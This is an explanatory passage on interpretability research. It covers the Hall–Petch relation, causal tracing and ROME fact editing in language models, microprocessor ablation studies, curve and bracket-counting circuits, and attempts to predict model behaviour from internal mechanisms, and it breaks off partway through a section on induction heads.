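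Researchers still disagree about why the relation works at ordinary grain sizes. Metals deform permanently when dislocations, line-shaped flaws in the arrangement of atoms, move through the grains. Hall and Petch thought that dislocations pile up at a grain boundary until the stress there is high enough to start movement in the next grain. Larger grains have room for longer pile-ups, which concentrate the stress more, so the metal yields under a smaller load. Cordero and colleagues object that no direct evidence links the length of the pile-ups to grain size. *The Dislocation Mechanics of Crystal/Polycrystal Plasticity* (2022) still defends Hall and Petch's explanation.

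Michael Ashby proposed another theory in 1970. If each grain deformed separately, gaps and overlaps would open between neighbours, so extra dislocations must form to keep the grains together. Smaller grains need more of these dislocations per unit volume, and the dislocations obstruct further movement. This theory also gives $1/\sqrt{d}$, but it implies $k$ should double when the permanent deformation is four times as large. In measurements, $k$ appears to rise by only about a third. Cordero and colleagues still consider it the theory most consistent with the evidence.

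Even the square root is in dispute. Li and colleagues plotted the published data against both $1/\sqrt{d}$ and $1/d$, and found that straight lines fitted almost equally well. They prefer $1/d$, or a version with a logarithm, because a dislocation has to curve more tightly in a smaller grain and the stress required is proportional to the curvature. The overwhelming odds they calculated in favour of their version rest on the assumption that, if the Hall–Petch relation were true, the data would be spread evenly above and below a certain line, which is a lot to assume about ordinary metals. Their later meta-analysis, *Quantitative explanation of the reported values of the Hall-Petch parameter* (Li, Bushby and Dunstan, 2018), is more convincing. They compared 61 estimates of $k$, which should be constant if the Hall–Petch relation holds, and found that the estimates depended strongly on the average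 grain size in each study.

Cordero and colleagues instead fitted the exponent separately for each metal. The average was 0.40, which they take as support for an exponent of one half rather than one, although the fits gave 0.29 for iron and 0.95 for tungsten. In tests with artificial data, Li and colleagues had found that errors in measuring grain size can make a standard fit return about half the true exponent. If the same bias affected the average of 0.40, the true value would be nearer 0.8.

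The choice of exponent matters much less for some designs than for others. Suppose an engineer has only the two strengths from the worked example, 144 MPa at 100 micrometres and 218 MPa at 25, and draws a curve of each kind through them:

| Grain diameter (µm) | Strength if it follows 1/√d (MPa) | Strength if it follows 1/d (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 | 144 |
| 50 | 175 | 169 |
| 25 | 218 | 218 |
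| 5 | 401 | 613 |

The curves differ by less than 4% for 50-micrometre grains, so the engineer can choose a treatment without knowing which theory is right. For 5-micrometre grains they differ by more than 200 MPa, and the engineer would need more measurements or a better explanation. A quantitative relation can therefore guide design before anyone has settled why it holds, if designers stay close to the conditions in which researchers measured it. Steelmakers already use such relations. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, gives formulae that combine grain size with other factors to calculate the strength of general-purpose steels. Even Li and colleagues, who regard $k$ as an artefact of fitting the wrong curve, acknowledge that industry uses the Hall–Petch relation to predict strength.

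## Facts located in language models, and the attempt to edit them there

Anyone with a copy of a language model can change its weights directly, but it is hard to know which of the billions of weights to change. If researchers could find the weights that hold a particular fact, they might be able to correct an outdated answer without retraining the model or disturbing anything else. Meng, Bau and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They located facts with a method called causal tracing, then designed a way of editing weights based on what they had found.

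### Causal tracing

A language model will usually complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find out which activations matter for this answer, the researchers run the model on the sentence three times.

The first run is normal, and they record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the third run they add the same noise, but at one token in one layer they put back the activations from the normal run, and let the model compute the rest from there. The effect of the restored state is

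$$P(\text{Seattle, with noise and one state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle, with noise}).$$

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced a similar sentence in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring a state had raised the probability to 46.2%, it would have reversed half of that drop.

Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure for every token and layer on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs near this position had effects of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States at the end of the sentence also had large effects, which is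 unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

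### How an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris

Causal tracing changes a model's activations for one run but not its weights. To change a fact permanently, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats one weight matrix in an MLP, $W$, as a lookup table. The activations entering $W$ act as a key that identifies the subject. Multiplying them by $W$ gives a value, which the MLP adds to the running list of numbers. Editing the model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

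The first step is to find the key, $k_*$. The researchers run the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by "Space Needle", and average the activations that enter the matrix at the last token of the name.

They then search for a value, $v_*$, to substitute for the MLP's usual output so that the model predicts "Paris". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing, but in a different city.

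Finally, they change the matrix so that the old key produces the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ describes which keys usually occur, and comes from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output moves by a fraction of the same change:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

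Suppose that keys have only two numbers, $C$ has no effect, and the Space Needle's key is (1, 0). The edit does not change the output for a key of (0, 1), but it changes the output for a key of (0.6, 0.8) by 60% as much as it changes the Space Needle's. If that key belonged to another Seattle landmark, the edit might damage a fact about that landmark.

To test the method, the researchers compiled a dataset of false statements called CounterFact. They checked whether the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one, whether it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and whether it kept the right answer for similar subjects. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately:

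| Method | New answer preferred | Preferred after rewording | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three. Meng and colleagues acknowledged its limits. An edit works in one direction, so changing a fact about the Space Needle may not change the model's answers about Paris. The edited model may also generate further false claims related to the new fact. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie from a physicist to a medical researcher, the model produced text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine. The researchers intended ROME for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to make many changes.

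They also tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, as the tracing results had suggested. They took this as confirmation that they had found where the facts were.

### Whether tracing predicts where an edit will work

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the two results also agreed for each fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and many seemed to be in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. If an edit has to reach the layer where the model stores a fact, those facts should have been harder to change.

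For each fact and layer, the researchers calculated how much of the lost probability tracing had restored. They compared this with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer, which they measured with a rewrite score:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}.$$

An edit that raised the probability of "Paris" from 1% to 90% would score 0.89/0.99, or about 0.9.

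At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6%. Together they accounted for 94.8%, so tracing added almost no information about editing success once the layer was known.

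One reason for caution is that the edits worked at nearly every layer. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the failures in the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship between tracing results and other measures of success, including how well the edit carried over to rewordings and whether it left facts about similar subjects unchanged. They got the same result with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when they located facts by ablation.

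The researchers also tested whether tracing was more useful for other kinds of edit. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and replacing the right answer with the one the model gave under noise. They also trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise, a task that has little practical use but closely resembles tracing. Across four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was clearest in the task designed to resemble tracing, but even there a builder would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early or middle layer.

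Correctly locating a fact in a model may not show where to edit it, because each layer adds its output to a running sum. Suppose, as a simplified example, that layers 16, 17 and 18 each add 2 points to the score for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 points to "Paris" will win by 10 to 6, although layer 6 contributed nothing to the original answer. Hase and colleagues wrote, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still found this puzzling, because later layers need the right input from earlier ones, and they left the explanation for others to test. It does fit the earlier conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable.

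Tracing still helped somewhat by drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But tracing shows where information is during a computation, while a builder who wants to edit a fact needs to know where a change will work best. The simplest baseline for choosing a layer is to try the edit at several layers and keep the best result.

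Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that a successful edit can also be poor evidence for a location. They wanted to make Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights, answer more truthfully. The model's attention is divided into 1,024 units called heads, and earlier researchers had used probes to pick out 16 that seemed to represent truthfulness. Adding a direction at those heads made the answers more truthful, while doing the same at random heads usually had no noticeable effect.

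This would normally count as strong evidence because it includes a comparison with random heads, but the method used to choose the change suited the selected heads. When Wang and Veitch then trained the change at each set of heads to be as effective as possible, the selected heads lost most of their advantage. Random heads often worked as well, and both sets were about as good as fine-tuning across all the heads. Wang and Veitch also tested 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were enough on their own, none with high probe accuracy.

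### The transistors that Donkey Kong needed

Nobody knows for certain where a language model stores a fact, so localisation methods are hard to check. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers already understood completely.

Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. Jonas and Kording used this wiring map to simulate the state of every transistor as the chip started up three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the few hundred others were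 necessary for only one game.

These transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add two numbers, and one game happened to need an operation that the others did not. Someone who knew nothing about computers might call them the Donkey Kong transistors or the Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording considered the results unlikely to carry over to other games. The ablations correctly showed which parts each game needed, but not what those parts did, so a designer could not use the results to work out how to change the game or build a better chip.

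Measuring activity had a similar problem. Jonas and Kording examined five transistors whose switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none was directly related to it. They suspected that the switching rates and the brightness both varied with the stage of the game. In the same way, the probes that seemed to detect truth had probably detected something correlated with it.

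Jonas and Kording criticised methods in neuroscience and warned against generalising too readily from a chip to a brain. Biologists have since drawn a similar lesson for their own field. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of single-cell research, argues for following gene activity over time and combining those measurements with deliberate changes to genes.

The comparison is only partly fair to language models. Starting a game involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording thought the ablations might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers can come closer to this with a language model by giving it many questions of the same type. They can also build a network in which they already know where certain knowledge is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers choose the weights that will store the knowledge before the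 model sees it, then check whether a localisation method finds those weights. They don't have to rely on another localisation method for the right answer.

### Localising the lookup instead of the answer

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, gave the most direct reply to Hase and colleagues. They agreed that causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, and found that editing the parts it identified often worked no better than training the whole model. They argued that tracing tends to select parts with a large effect on the output. Many of these parts only turn a fact into an answer after other parts have retrieved it, so editing them may hide the fact but leave it elsewhere in the model.

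They tested this on facts about which sports athletes play. They trained probes at successive layers of three models to read an athlete's sport from the activations. In some layers the probes' accuracy rose quickly, which suggested that the MLPs there were looking up the sport. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs to give certain athletes a different sport. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the parts found by tracing, random parts, all the MLPs, and the whole model.

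On multiple-choice versions of the prompt, the models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than the others. In a harder test, the researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. If the edit had removed the facts, this retraining should not bring them back. As much as 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probing also showed that the early layers of models edited by tracing still represented the original sports almost perfectly.

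This localisation helped a builder choose which weights to train, and comparisons with random and unlocalised training support the claim that it improved results. However, there is little evidence that it helps across tasks. When the task was to change every athlete in one sport to golf, most choices of location worked about equally well. With CounterFact, training the lookup layers again gave better results on multiple-choice questions, but Guo and colleagues could not compare relearning because none of the edited models recovered the facts.

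The model itself may also affect how cleanly someone can remove a fact. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports experiments that varied only the model, keeping the data and three removal methods fixed. Models whose internal representations were less entangled lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep. If builders can learn to train less entangled models, measuring entanglement might become more useful than locating a single fact.

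### Editing under realistic conditions

More recent tests are much less favourable to fact editing than the original results. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions from three widely used datasets. Six methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. ROME reached 58.5%, slightly below the 61.1% of a fine-tuning method called FT-M. On the newer Llama-3-8b, ROME was ahead, by 69.1% to 56.0%.

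Most of the difference came from how researchers tested the edits. Many used teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that in this method, the tester gives the model the question together with the correct answer, and the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model is given "Horacio" before it has to produce "Coppola", even if it would have started with another name.

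Earlier tests also cut off the reply at the length of the correct answer. One edited model was asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon and replied "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A test that stopped after "April 1st" would have counted this as correct. In an experiment on Llama-3-8b without task instructions, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the reply ran until the model ended it.

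A product would need many corrections over time, and the results for repeated edits were worse. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, models edited with ROME or MEMIT gave the intended answer to no more than 0.2% of the edited questions. FT-M averaged 40.5% across three models, but scored only 0.4% to 20.4% on unrelated questions. In a separate experiment on Llama-3-8b, MEMIT worked better when it made all the edits in one batch, but no batch size brought either MEMIT or FT-M above 30% at 1,000 edits. When Yang and colleagues added edits in groups of 20, the later groups disrupted the earlier ones. Under ROME's formula, each edit also changes the output for any key that overlaps with the one it targets, which could be one cause of such disruption.

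Newer methods try to protect unrelated knowledge, but a short test can make them look safer than they are. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) examined up to 100 successive edits to medical knowledge. MEMIT deteriorated quickly, while AlphaEdit, which restricts edits to changes that should not affect other facts, maintained moderate performance. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability* (Anand, 2026) examined 1,000 edits. After these edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.5% on a general exam with four choices per question, where guessing would score about 25%. Two of the four other combinations of model and method also fell to the level of guessing, even though all the edits still succeeded by the usual measure.

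Anand found a subtler problem in models that still did well on the exam. Many products give a model documents to use, and when a document contradicts what the model learned in training, its answer can follow only one of them. Anand tested such conflicts on facts that nobody had edited. After 1,000 edits with a cautious form of fine-tuning, Qwen's exam score was unchanged at 62.75%, but its confidence predicted much less reliably whether it had chosen the right answer. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no such effect. In a deliberately difficult test with correct, outdated and misleading documents, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the fine-tuning edits and to 45.4% after edits with MEMIT.

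The damage from MEMIT came from the combination of its changes to five layers. When Anand applied any single layer's changes to the original model, almost nothing happened, and leaving out any one layer's changes removed only about half of the harm. A builder who checked the layers separately would have concluded that every change was safe. These results come from two small models, and the size of the effect on one of them varied threefold with the order of the edits, but they show why testing only the edited facts is not enough.

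Builders can also add a fact to a model without locating where it stores facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared editing methods by how deeply a model came to believe a new fact, including whether it applied the fact in related contexts. Edits based on knowledge of the model's internals failed this test. Fine-tuning on documents that another language model wrote to be consistent with the fact often passed, but was less reliable for claims that contradicted basic world knowledge. So far, designing the training documents has worked better than editing individual weights for getting a model to use a new fact and not just repeat it.

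## Circuits used to rebuild a part or to predict errors

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as detecting a curve or counting brackets. An explanation of a circuit has to describe what each part computes and how the weights between the parts produce the result, whereas causal tracing only locates the parts. Researchers can check an explanation by rebuilding the circuit from the description alone and seeing whether the copy works. They can also use the explanation to predict which inputs the network should get wrong, then test it on those inputs.

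### Curve detectors built by hand

InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs, has ten neurons that respond to curves at different orientations. *Curve Detectors* describes them as a good test case because they are only slightly more complex than the edge detectors that most researchers agree form in the first layer of such networks, and because anyone can test them with computer-drawn curves.

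In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the network builds these neurons. The first layer detects edges at various angles. Later layers combine the edges into rough lines, then into cleaner lines and early versions of curves, and finally into curves.

The weights follow the geometry of the curve. An arc like the top of a circle rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right. A neuron that detects this arc therefore needs positive weights from detectors of rising lines on the left, level lines in the middle and falling lines on the right. If each weight is 1 and each line detector outputs 1 when its line is present, the arc gives a total of 3, while a straight level line gives 1. Rotating the whole pattern gives a detector for another orientation.

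Chris Olah, a co-author, used this explanation to set the weights of a new network without looking at InceptionV1's weights. A small Python program filled in about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. This was manageable because many of the neurons are rotated copies of each other, which reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50. When the researchers showed both networks synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons responded much like those in InceptionV1.

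This is strong evidence for the explanation, since a badly mistaken one would be unlikely to produce a working part. But drawn curves are much simpler than photographs, and the handmade detectors handled colours and textures less well than the natural ones. For a builder, the more useful measure is how much of the network's lost accuracy returns when handmade neurons replace the natural ones, because the natural neurons may have other functions that a test with drawn curves would miss.

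Even a perfect copy would have failed the test of gain, because ordinary training had already produced the detectors. A builder might use the repeated pattern to design a network that saves weights by rotating one set instead of learning each orientation separately. To show that this helps, someone would have to compare the new design with ordinary training.

### How a bracket-counting circuit exposed two errors

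Language models are harder to take apart in this way. In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron has many connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the training to make the models easier to read. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

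OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. Each task was a choice between two continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an automatic procedure looked for the smallest set of parts that could still do it when every other part was frozen at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed the model's performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

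One task was to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It needs two when its last item is another list. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a day working out the circuit for this task. The numbers that represent an opening bracket include a marker that identifies it. An attention head averages this marker over all the tokens so far, with almost equal weight on each, and the average serves as a measure of nesting depth. Another attention head then makes the model predict two closing brackets only if the depth is above a threshold.

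The weakness is in the averaging. If the marker is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, then

$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}.$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 0.08. After 20 tokens, a flat list gives 1/20 = 0.05 and a nested list with two opening brackets gives 2/20 = 0.10, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 50 tokens, its signal falls to 2/50 = 0.04, and we would expect the model to close it with only one bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the model close the list with two brackets instead of one, because it raises the signal from 0.05 to about 0.10.

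Gao and colleagues found both errors. The complete model, not just the isolated circuit, failed on long nested lists, and its failures tracked the shrinking depth signal. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. They may average in the same way or have another mechanism with the same weakness.

The explanation therefore passes the test of prediction on a small scale, but it is less clear whether it helps a builder. Someone who tried longer and longer lists would have found one of the errors without looking inside the model, although few testers would think of putting a stray bracket in a comment. The circuit also suggests changes to design variables, such as adding longer lists to the training data or giving the model a way to count that does not depend on an average, but a builder would still have to test them.

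Even this circuit was more complex than the three steps suggest. The six internal channels in the explanation had 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts the researchers left out of the explanation had another 1,217. They thought it would be difficult to trace the circuit without first choosing a task, which limits the use of tracing for finding errors that nobody has thought to look for.

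### The cost of a readable network

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as dense models of comparable capability, partly because of the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. When the non-zero weights are scattered irregularly, most of the operations in the fast units are multiplications by zero.

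At a fixed model size, greater sparsity makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by enlarging the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights, but they struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They conclude that it will be infeasible to train the most capable models this way. Sparsity is therefore a design variable with a known effect on readability, but one that few builders could use in a product.

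They also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to perform matching computations, with a translator at each layer that converted the activations of one model into those of the other. They then took a double-quoted piece of text, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results on a four-layer model, but they suggest that sparsity could take less compute when used to study a dense model on one narrow task.

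Later work has gone from circuits down to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines one of the sparse coding models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models. That makes it easier to describe what a weight does, but a builder would also need to know what happens when the weight changes.

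### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Two explanations of a network can fit all the existing evidence and still imply different behaviour on new inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation system that might choose grammatical gender directly or use a person's profession as a proxy. Both explanations can be reproducible, but only a test on unfamiliar sentences can show which one justifies changing the system.

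Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, set up this kind of ambiguity on purpose. They trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of parentheses as valid or invalid. A model could check only that a sequence had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or it could also check that they were properly nested. Nesting requires that at every position $j$,

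$$o(j) \ge c(j),$$

where $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses up to that point. The sequence "(())" satisfies both rules, while ")(" has equal numbers but is not nested. Every training example satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could get all of them right with either rule.

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. Some models accepted nearly all of these sequences, while others rejected most of them. Changing only the initial weights or the order of the training data could change accuracy on this test by more than 90 percentage points. A builder could not have chosen between these models using ordinary test scores alone.

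The researchers tried to predict the difference from how attention behaved on familiar sequences. In some models, an attention head consistently separated positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. They predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the wrongly ordered sequences. Only 68% of the models that followed the nesting rule had such a head, so the method missed the rest.

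They did a similar study with 79 models that turned statements into questions. The correct rule in English is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb, not the first auxiliary in the sentence, so "The dogs that do wait will move" becomes "Will the dogs that do wait move?" The training sentences fit both rules. Of the models with a head that focused on the main auxiliary, 76% followed the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences. Checking for such a head identified 85% of the models that followed the rule.

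The researchers calculated these percentages for the models they had studied, but they also report that attention patterns predicted the rule in held-out models. Attention patterns still helped predict the rule after they controlled for the number of layers and the other training settings. This control matters because a builder can predict a lot from depth alone. No one-layer model learned the nesting rule, and only 2% of two-layer models leaned towards plain counting.

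In an ablation, Li and colleagues forced every attention head to spread its attention evenly and repeated the test on wrongly ordered sequences. In models where a head always picked out the violations of the nesting rule, accuracy fell. But most heads picked out violations in some sequences and the remaining positions in others, depending on how the sequence ended. In models with these heads, the ablation surprisingly improved accuracy. A head could therefore be a good sign that a model followed the nesting rule and still make the model worse at following it.

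In the question task, switching off the predictive heads left the behaviour on unfamiliar sentences essentially unchanged, so the heads predict that behaviour but contribute little to it. They could help someone choose between finished models, but trying to strengthen the nesting rule by encouraging more of these heads to form might make the model worse.

The ablations also show that a test on familiar inputs reveals little about how much a part matters on unfamiliar ones. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models (0.24), so a builder who removes a part because ablating it didn't change the usual test results could be removing something that matters on other inputs.

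Weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the weights, had a clear effect in the study's smallest models. Without it, 18 of 30 one-layer models judged unfamiliar sequences by their first symbol alone, though none did this on familiar ones. No model trained with weight decay used this shortcut. Weight decay also made two-layer models more likely to learn the nesting rule, but three-layer models more likely to learn the counting rule.

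A simpler way to find out which rule a model follows is to test it on the 1,000 sequences. The attention method would be most useful when nobody has the unfamiliar inputs yet. In this study, though, the researchers already knew the two possible rules and could look for a pattern that matched one of them. They acknowledge that finding such a pattern will be harder outside artificial tasks.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

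Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which of a single model's answers would be right, rather than comparing models. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about 8 billion weights. In one of their five tasks, the model must judge whether an item's price falls between two limits. To answer correctly, it has to compare the price with both limits and combine the results. Earlier research had found where the activations carry these intermediate results.

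Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses this knowledge to check a new answer. The researchers take the intermediate result from the model's run on the new prompt and transplant it into runs on $k$ other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model is solving the new prompt in its usual way, the transplanted result should have the usual effect on the answer. In simplified form,

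$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{transplants with the expected effect}}{k}.$$

If 18 of 20 transplants have the expected effect, the score is 0.9, and the answer is probably right. When the score is low, something other than the usual mechanism may have produced the answer.

The researchers compared this with two simpler methods: the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer, and an ordinary probe. The probe was trained on right and wrong answers to predict correctness from the activations at the last token of the prompt. They measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

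On familiar inputs, the simpler methods were often just as good. The probe scored 0.955 on the price task, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. The picture changed when the researchers altered details that should not affect the answers:

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best version) | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
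|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between limits: new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Identifying a person in a sentence: new language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts: new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction: reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

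Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes tested. On the price task, the probe fell from 0.955 to 0.627 when the currency changed. A probe can learn any of the many activation patterns that accompany right answers on familiar prompts, but only a few of those patterns still work in a new currency. Huang and colleagues found that the patterns that kept working generally had a causal effect on the answer.

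This is one of the clearest cases so far in which knowledge of a mechanism beats the baseline. However, researchers must first find the mechanism, and every check then requires $k$ extra runs of the model. The advantage was also smaller when they understood the mechanism only partly. On MMLU with distracting text, the advantage over confidence was 0.04, probably because questions about law and algebra share little except the multiple-choice format.

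The scores also come from test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In a product that is right 96% of the time, even a good method could raise more false alarms than true ones. So a builder would need to choose a threshold on realistic data before using the score to decide which answers to withhold or send to a person.

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict how it will behave, while Li and colleagues predicted behaviour from heads that sometimes worked against it. These results are compatible because the two studies predicted different things. In Li and colleagues' parentheses study, whatever led a model to learn nesting during training may also have produced the heads, so the heads could identify a type of model without causing its behaviour. To predict whether a single answer is right, it helps to check whether the model carried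 out the relevant computation on that input. But a causal effect alone is not enough. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it later makes a mistake.

### Whether the results carry over to larger models

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards. The handmade curve circuit has about 50,000 weights, and the parentheses models have between 53,000 and 153,000. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* accepts simplified experiments as controlled testbeds but warns that their findings may not transfer. For example, many studies examine a model's choice of a single next token, whereas people use models to write long replies. Gao and colleagues also suggest that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

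The use of an 8-billion-weight Llama model weakens the objection about size, but not the one about narrow tasks. The method worked best on problems with a short, known solution, and much of what people ask a chatbot to do doesn't have such a solution.

Small models can still be useful if researchers know what carries over. Durand could not be sure that his propeller charts would apply to full-size aircraft until Lesley's flights tested them. The long-list error similarly checks one finding about a sparse model. There is also some broader evidence that sparse models resemble dense ones. The tokens that a sparse model predicts poorly are largely those that a dense model predicts poorly, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models that started from different random weights.

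Researchers have also used an explanation to work out how to make a model fail. Li and colleagues describe work by Gurnee and others on a counting task, in which the model's attention patterns suggested a specific way to do this. The researchers used that finding to build a kind of visual illusion for the model, and it confirmed their explanation. Tests like this are a practical way to extend the evidence to larger models, because they require an explanation of only one behaviour, not the whole network.

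## Recall circuits and the design of new architectures

Researchers have used the induction head, a circuit that lets a language model continue a pattern from earlier in its input, to design new networks as well as to test existing ones. It has led to some changes in transformers and influenced a few competing architectures, though less directly than some accounts suggest.

### How an induction head works

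Suppose that a model reads "red fox blue owl red", with one token per word. If the pattern repeats, the next word is "fox". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers work together to predict it. The first head gives each token a record of the one before it:

| Position | Token | Record of the previous token |
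|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none |
| 2 | fox | red |
| 3 | blue | fox |
| 4 | owl | blue |
| 5 | red | owl |

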